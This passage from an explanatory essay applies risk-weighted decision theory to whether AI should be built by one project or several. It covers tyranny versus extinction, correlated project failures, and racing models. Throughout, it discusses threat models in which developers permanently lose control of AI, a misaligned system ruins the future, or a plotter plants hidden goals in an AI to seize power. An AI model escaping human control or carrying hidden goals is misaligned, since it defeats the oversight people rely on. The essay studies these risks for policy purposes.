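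The reply in the same discussion questions the assumption behind the 10%. Anyone attempting a coup with AI has to trust the AI completely, because most people would oppose the plan and so couldn't be relied on to supervise the AI. If the AI still hands power to the plotter, developers had probably succeeded in keeping AI under control, so an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Human takeover would then mostly replace futures with no takeover. If it replaced only those, every percentage point of human takeover would be a loss for both Ruth and Daniel.

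### When the ranking is uncertain

A person may reasonably be unsure whether tyranny or extinction is worse. One way to represent this doubt is to include it in the gamble. In the next table, the committee keeps the probabilities from the first example but is unsure whether tyranny has a utility of −100 and extinction 0, or the reverse.

| Probability that tyranny is worse | Ruth: concentrated, diffuse | Daniel: concentrated, diffuse |
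|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66, 52.5 | 45.2, 27.1 |
| 50% | 65, 57 | 43.3, 35.4 |
| 87% | 64.3, 60.3 | 41.8, 41.8 |
| 100% | 64, 61.5 | 41.4, 44.1 |

Daniel should choose diffusion only if he is at least 87% sure that tyranny is worse. If he is only 50% sure, the chance of ending up with whatever is actually worst is 5% under concentration and 5.5% under diffusion, so the difference behind his original choice is gone. He should then choose concentration because it offers a better chance of flourishing. The threshold is almost the same if he averages the two possible utilities of each outcome before applying his risk function.

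Whether uncertainty favours concentration or diffusion depends on the probabilities. If they were swapped, the same doubt would favour diffusion, and Daniel would need to be at least 87% sure that extinction is worse before he chose concentration. The method also assumes that both views of tyranny fit on one scale, with the worst outcome equally bad on each. Someone who thinks that tyranny might be either ten times worse than extinction or slightly less bad should give more weight to the first possibility.

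### Measures that lower both risks

The committee could avoid some of this difficulty by looking for measures that reduce the risks of both tyranny and extinction. 80,000 Hours gives the example of alignment audits, in which outsiders test whether an AI system has hidden goals. An audit could find a goal that a plotter planted or one that arose by accident in training. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favour transparency, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be like.

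Suppose that audits of a concentrated project cut the risks of tyranny and extinction by one percentage point each and raised the chance of mediocre survival by two. The project's value to Daniel would rise from 41.4 to 45.1, above diffusion's 44.1. He would welcome the audits whether he ranked tyranny or extinction last, because he prefers mediocre survival to both.

Institutions can also mix the two arrangements. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) combines competing open-source, public and private development with independent oversight bodies that can demand evidence. This might keep much of the protection that each arrangement offers, but whoever controls the oversight bodies then has some of the power that worries opponents of concentration. 80,000 Hours notes that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for a government to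 do so.

### From illustration to estimate

No published work appears to apply REU by name to the choice between concentrated and diffuse AI development. Pettigrew comes closest, but he compares preventing extinction with hastening it and doesn't ask how many organizations should build AI.

An application would need probabilities for each outcome under each arrangement. Surveys of the overall risk of AI catastrophe can't supply them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closer because it asked about each risk with and without safeguards, and it treats reckless competition between developers or states as a separate risk. A similar study could describe a concentrated and a diffuse arrangement precisely, then ask the same experts how likely extinction and lasting tyranny would be under each. Their answers would still be personal judgments, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection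 would still apply, but we could see whether the experts agree on which risks rise and by roughly how much.

It would also need a measure of how bad tyranny is. Suppose a researcher asks people to choose between certain extinction and a coin flip between flourishing and lasting tyranny, and Ruth and Daniel are both indifferent. If extinction is at 0 and flourishing at 100, Ruth's indifference means she puts tyranny at −100. Daniel gives the better outcome of the coin flip a weight of only a quarter, so his indifference means he puts tyranny at about −33. With that value and the first example's probabilities, he should favour concentrated development. But a researcher who assumed he valued tyranny as Ruth does, and then applied his risk function, would report that he favours diffusion.

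## One AI project or several: spreading bets and multiplying failures

People who favour many AI projects sometimes compare them to a diversified portfolio, because if one goes wrong, the others may still go right. REU gives a cautious person like Daniel a reason to spread bets, one that Ruth doesn't have. But this reason applies only if one project's failure leaves the others' successes intact, and people disagree about whether it would.

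### Splitting a donation

Buchak imagines a donor who can give $200 to one charity or split it between two. Each $100 a charity receives, whether the first or the second, adds 2 units of utility if that charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't. For now, she assumes nothing else about the world is uncertain.

Suppose that each approach has an even chance of working. Giving everything to one charity adds either 2 or 4, while splitting the money adds 2, 3 or 4. Both options have an expected utility of 3, so Ruth is indifferent. With r(p) = p², Daniel's values depend on how the two charities' successes are related:

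| | All to one charity | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Both work or neither does | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Independent | 2.5 | 2.625 |
| Exactly one works | 2.5 | 3 |

Buchak shows that a strictly risk-avoidant donor prefers to split money between equally promising charities unless their successes are perfectly correlated. Such a donor will even give up some expected value to split. With independent charities, Daniel would still split his money if the second charity had only a 37% chance of working, which lowers the expected utility of splitting from 3 to 2.87.

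Buchak also describes three situations in which Daniel might not split his donation. First, one charity may insure against a danger that the world already faces. Suppose the world would be 3 units worse off in exactly the cases where charity A's approach works, perhaps because A's vitamins fight a disease that may be spreading. Giving everything to A is then worth 1.25 to Daniel, and splitting is worth 0.875. Second, if there is enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, in the way Tarsney describes, the charity with the higher expected value may stochastically dominate the split. Third, if everyone else gives to A, Daniel should give everything to B, since this spreads the total more evenly.

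The last exception matters to anyone funding AI research. If nearly every existing project relies on one method of keeping AI under control, a cautious funder should back a different method instead of dividing the money among projects that share that one.

### How five projects might combine

Suppose, for illustration, that five AI projects each have a 5% chance of failing, independently of one another. A project fails if its developers permanently lose control of its AI. The future is worth 1 if everything goes well and 0 if humanity dies out or loses control everywhere. (The example leaves out lasting tyranny, whose ranking against extinction could change the choice.)

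If each project shapes a fifth of the future, each success adds 0.2. Let Pₖ be the probability that at least k projects succeed. Then

REU = 0.2 × [r(P₁) + r(P₂) + r(P₃) + r(P₄) + r(P₅)]

All five succeed with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, at least four with probability 0.977, and at least three with probability 0.999. With r(p) = p², the REU is 0.2 × (1.000 + 1.000 + 0.998 + 0.955 + 0.599) = 0.910. A single project has an REU of 0.95² = 0.9025.

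If any failure ruins everything, the future is good only when all five projects succeed. The expected utility is then 0.774, and the REU is 0.774² = 0.599. The table adds two possibilities.

| | EU | REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 0.950 | 0.9025 |
| Five, each shaping a fifth of the future | 0.950 | 0.910 |
| Five, any failure ruins everything | 0.774 | 0.599 |
| Five, only the winner's system matters | 0.950 | 0.9025 |
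| Five, any four can contain one failure | 0.977 | 0.955 |

Spreading the future over five projects raises its value to Daniel by less than 0.008, because failures are already rare. If each project had an even chance of failing, spreading would raise the future's value to him from 0.25 to 0.38. When any failure is fatal, having five projects instead of one lowers the future's value by 0.30 for Daniel and 0.18 for Ruth. How failures combine therefore matters much more here than anyone's attitude to risk.

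Even a small chance that a failure would spread would cancel Daniel's gain. Suppose most failures destroy only the failed project's fifth of the total, but some spread and destroy everything. He should prefer a single project if more than about one failure in 50 would spread.

Several projects might not each keep a share of the future. An article in Lawfare argues, though, that AI has few of the network effects that would let the first developer stay dominant, and that rivals quickly copy what that developer learns. This suggests that several projects could matter at once, but also that dangerous capabilities would spread.

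*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives reasons to expect a leading developer to stay ahead. Users' data can improve its model, the model can speed up its research, and customers may find it hard to switch. If one developer wins everything, starting with five doesn't spread the risk, and may increase it if the winner got ahead by being careless.

### When projects fail together

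So far we have assumed that the projects fail independently. Suppose instead that there is some chance that they share a fate, meaning that all five succeed or all five fail, perhaps because they use the same training method. Otherwise they fail independently. Each still has a 5% chance of failing, and the chance of a shared fate equals the correlation between any two projects' failures. The table gives the REU with r(p) = p².

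| Chance of a shared fate | Each shapes a fifth | Any failure ruins everything | Four can contain one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.910 | 0.599 | 0.955 |
| 50% | 0.904 | 0.743 | 0.929 |
| 80% | 0.903 | 0.837 | 0.913 |
| 100% | 0.9025 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |

If there is a 50% chance that all five projects succeed or fail together, spreading the future over them loses three-quarters of its small benefit. That chance also makes the second structure less dangerous, because five failures at once do no more damage than one. But it weakens containment, since the projects that should contain a failure may have failed too. If the projects are certain to succeed or fail together, five projects are the same gamble as one, so Daniel has no reason to prefer either.

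Some evidence suggests that AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers are now known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Possible causes include overlapping training data, similar use of human feedback and the models' shared transformer design. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also discusses the idea that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs.

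We shouldn't put 0.8 straight into the table. Two forecasters who give every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make identical errors without sharing any flaw. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models seem to agree too much depends on what we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we study. Some of the forecasting questions may also have been in the training data. And a tendency to make the same bad predictions may be weak evidence of whether systems would escape human control together.

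Disagreement about which safety method works can give an ambiguity-averse person a separate reason to fund several. Suppose charity A's approach has either a 25% or a 75% chance of working, and B's chance is 75% if A's is 25% and 25% if A's is 75%, perhaps because the two rely on opposing theories. With α = 0.25, giving everything to one charity is worth 2.75. Splitting is worth 3, because its expected utility is 3 whichever theory is right. Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion would give no such reason to split if both chances could be low together.

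### The debate over a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether the United States should merge its artificial general intelligence (AGI) projects or close all but the leading one. AGI here means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be good or bad, but tentatively concludes that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

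A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. But its internal teams might still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition can also improve safety if companies check one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining American computing power could lengthen the US lead and give the country time to slow down when the danger was greatest. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a US government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. Bureaucracy and weaker innovation could also shorten the lead.

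Theft is closest to the structure in which any failure is fatal, since a thief needs to break into only one project to get a dangerous model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Should there be just one western AGI project* supposes that hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. If there were three projects and hackers divided their efforts, the chance might fall to 33% for each, but the chance of at least one successful break-in would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Forethought agrees that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks.

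### Draws from an urn

The same commenter thinks the note missed an important argument. Building an AGI is like drawing a ball from an urn that contains aligned systems, which do what we want, and misaligned ones, which don't. More projects mean more draws. If a misaligned system can undo the good done by an aligned one, we should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully. If each draw independently carries a 5% risk, we are more likely than not to have drawn a misaligned system after 14 draws.

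The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. The commenter points out that people die easily and can't be brought back, that threats against a few people might be enough to gain control, and that biotechnology seems to favour attackers. An aligned system built three months before a misaligned one might therefore give little protection. The commenter accepts that some defences would work, but thinks most of them amount to central control over who may build AI.

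One reply is that a single responsible project could make the others safer ("one good apple saves the bunch"). It could share a reliable way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous, or show that safe development can make money. The original commenter estimates that these would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing the risk if they happened, but doubts that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

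The person replying would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. The single project is worth 0.4 to Ruth and 0.16 to Daniel. The five projects are worth 1 to both of them if one aligned system can save everyone, and 0 if one misaligned system can ruin everything. If each project shapes a fifth of the future, the five are worth 0.4 to both, so Ruth is indifferent but Daniel strongly prefers them to the single project. Spreading the risk helps him much more here than in the earlier example because failure is much more likely.

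The two commenters might also both be right, but at different times. The one who replied expects that good projects can rescue the situation over the next few years, but thinks this could easily reverse once AI is powerful enough to design weapons that could end the world. A single failure could then kill everyone before even capable defenders responded.

The number of projects is also only a rough guide to the number of draws. One project that trains five new systems, each with an independent 5% chance of being misaligned, takes the same total risk as five projects that train one each. Merging projects helps only if the merged project takes fewer risks or takes more care over each. Many companies could instead adapt and sell a single carefully tested model, as Forethought suggests for limiting a central project's power. That might leave only one main draw, though a flaw in the model could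 affect every company that used it.

### How racing changes each project's chance of failure

We have assumed that a project is equally likely to fail whether or not it has rivals. But if racing makes projects less careful, five projects could be worse than one even when their failures don't spread. The table gives the highest chance of failure per project at which Daniel would still choose five independent projects over one project with a 5% chance of failing.

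| How the five projects combine | Highest acceptable chance of failure for each |
|---|---|
| Any failure ruins everything | 1.0% |
| Each shapes a fifth of the future | 5.5% |
| Four can contain one failure | 7.6% |

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause catastrophe when it arrives. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

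Their model has other remedies besides reducing the number of firms. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can reduce the risk, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster. A public project that put safety first could also lead private firms to be more cautious.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab hopes to gain. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

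N × d + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, d is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. (π falls as labs are added, but not by enough to offset this.)

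With three labs, Gan's values give a required reduction of (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5), or about 8.3% a month. If a common rule set one pace for all the labs to maximise their joint gains, the required reduction would be only 0.25%, so labs would accept far more delay.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Months from automated coding to AI that surpasses top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
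|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so extra labs increase the risk only by making every lab go faster. In a second version, each lab adds its own hazard. Labs may then slow down as more join, but in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, the total risk still rises with each added lab.

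These figures illustrate the incentives but are not estimates of the real risk. The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The model is also built on the assumption that any lab's catastrophe affects everyone, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

Similar technology can make racing worse. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release AI early or test it first. Releasing early is most valuable when both firms' systems turn out to be safe, because a head start over the rival is then worth having. Similar technology makes the safety of the two systems more correlated, so both are safe together more often and early release becomes more tempting. But correlation can also make a firm wait, since its rival's release will reveal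 whether its own system is safe. This incentive to wait depends on the model's assumption that firms can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, and nobody could learn from a release that caused human extinction.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players could make unsafe moves that paid more and advanced them faster but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind led players to make unsafe choices. Theory had left this open, since *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that a developer who learns that it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. The experiment doesn't show how people would act if one player's failure could ruin everyone, because an unsafe player's setback affected only that player.

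Competing firms might also slow down out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a pattern in which the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The trailing firm keeps racing, so development can still run ahead of safety.

Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. In Gan's model, labs also respond to safety requirements alone by racing harder, so making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so it doesn't slow the race in this model.

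Under Gan's common rule, three labs face the same 6% risk as a single lab, if adding labs doesn't itself add hazard. Slowing development would then not require merging the labs. The commenter who proposed the urn argument thinks any rule strict enough to do this would in effect be centralisation, because one authority would decide who could train which models and when. One of the note's authors replied that such an authority would still be very different from one project with sole control of the technology.
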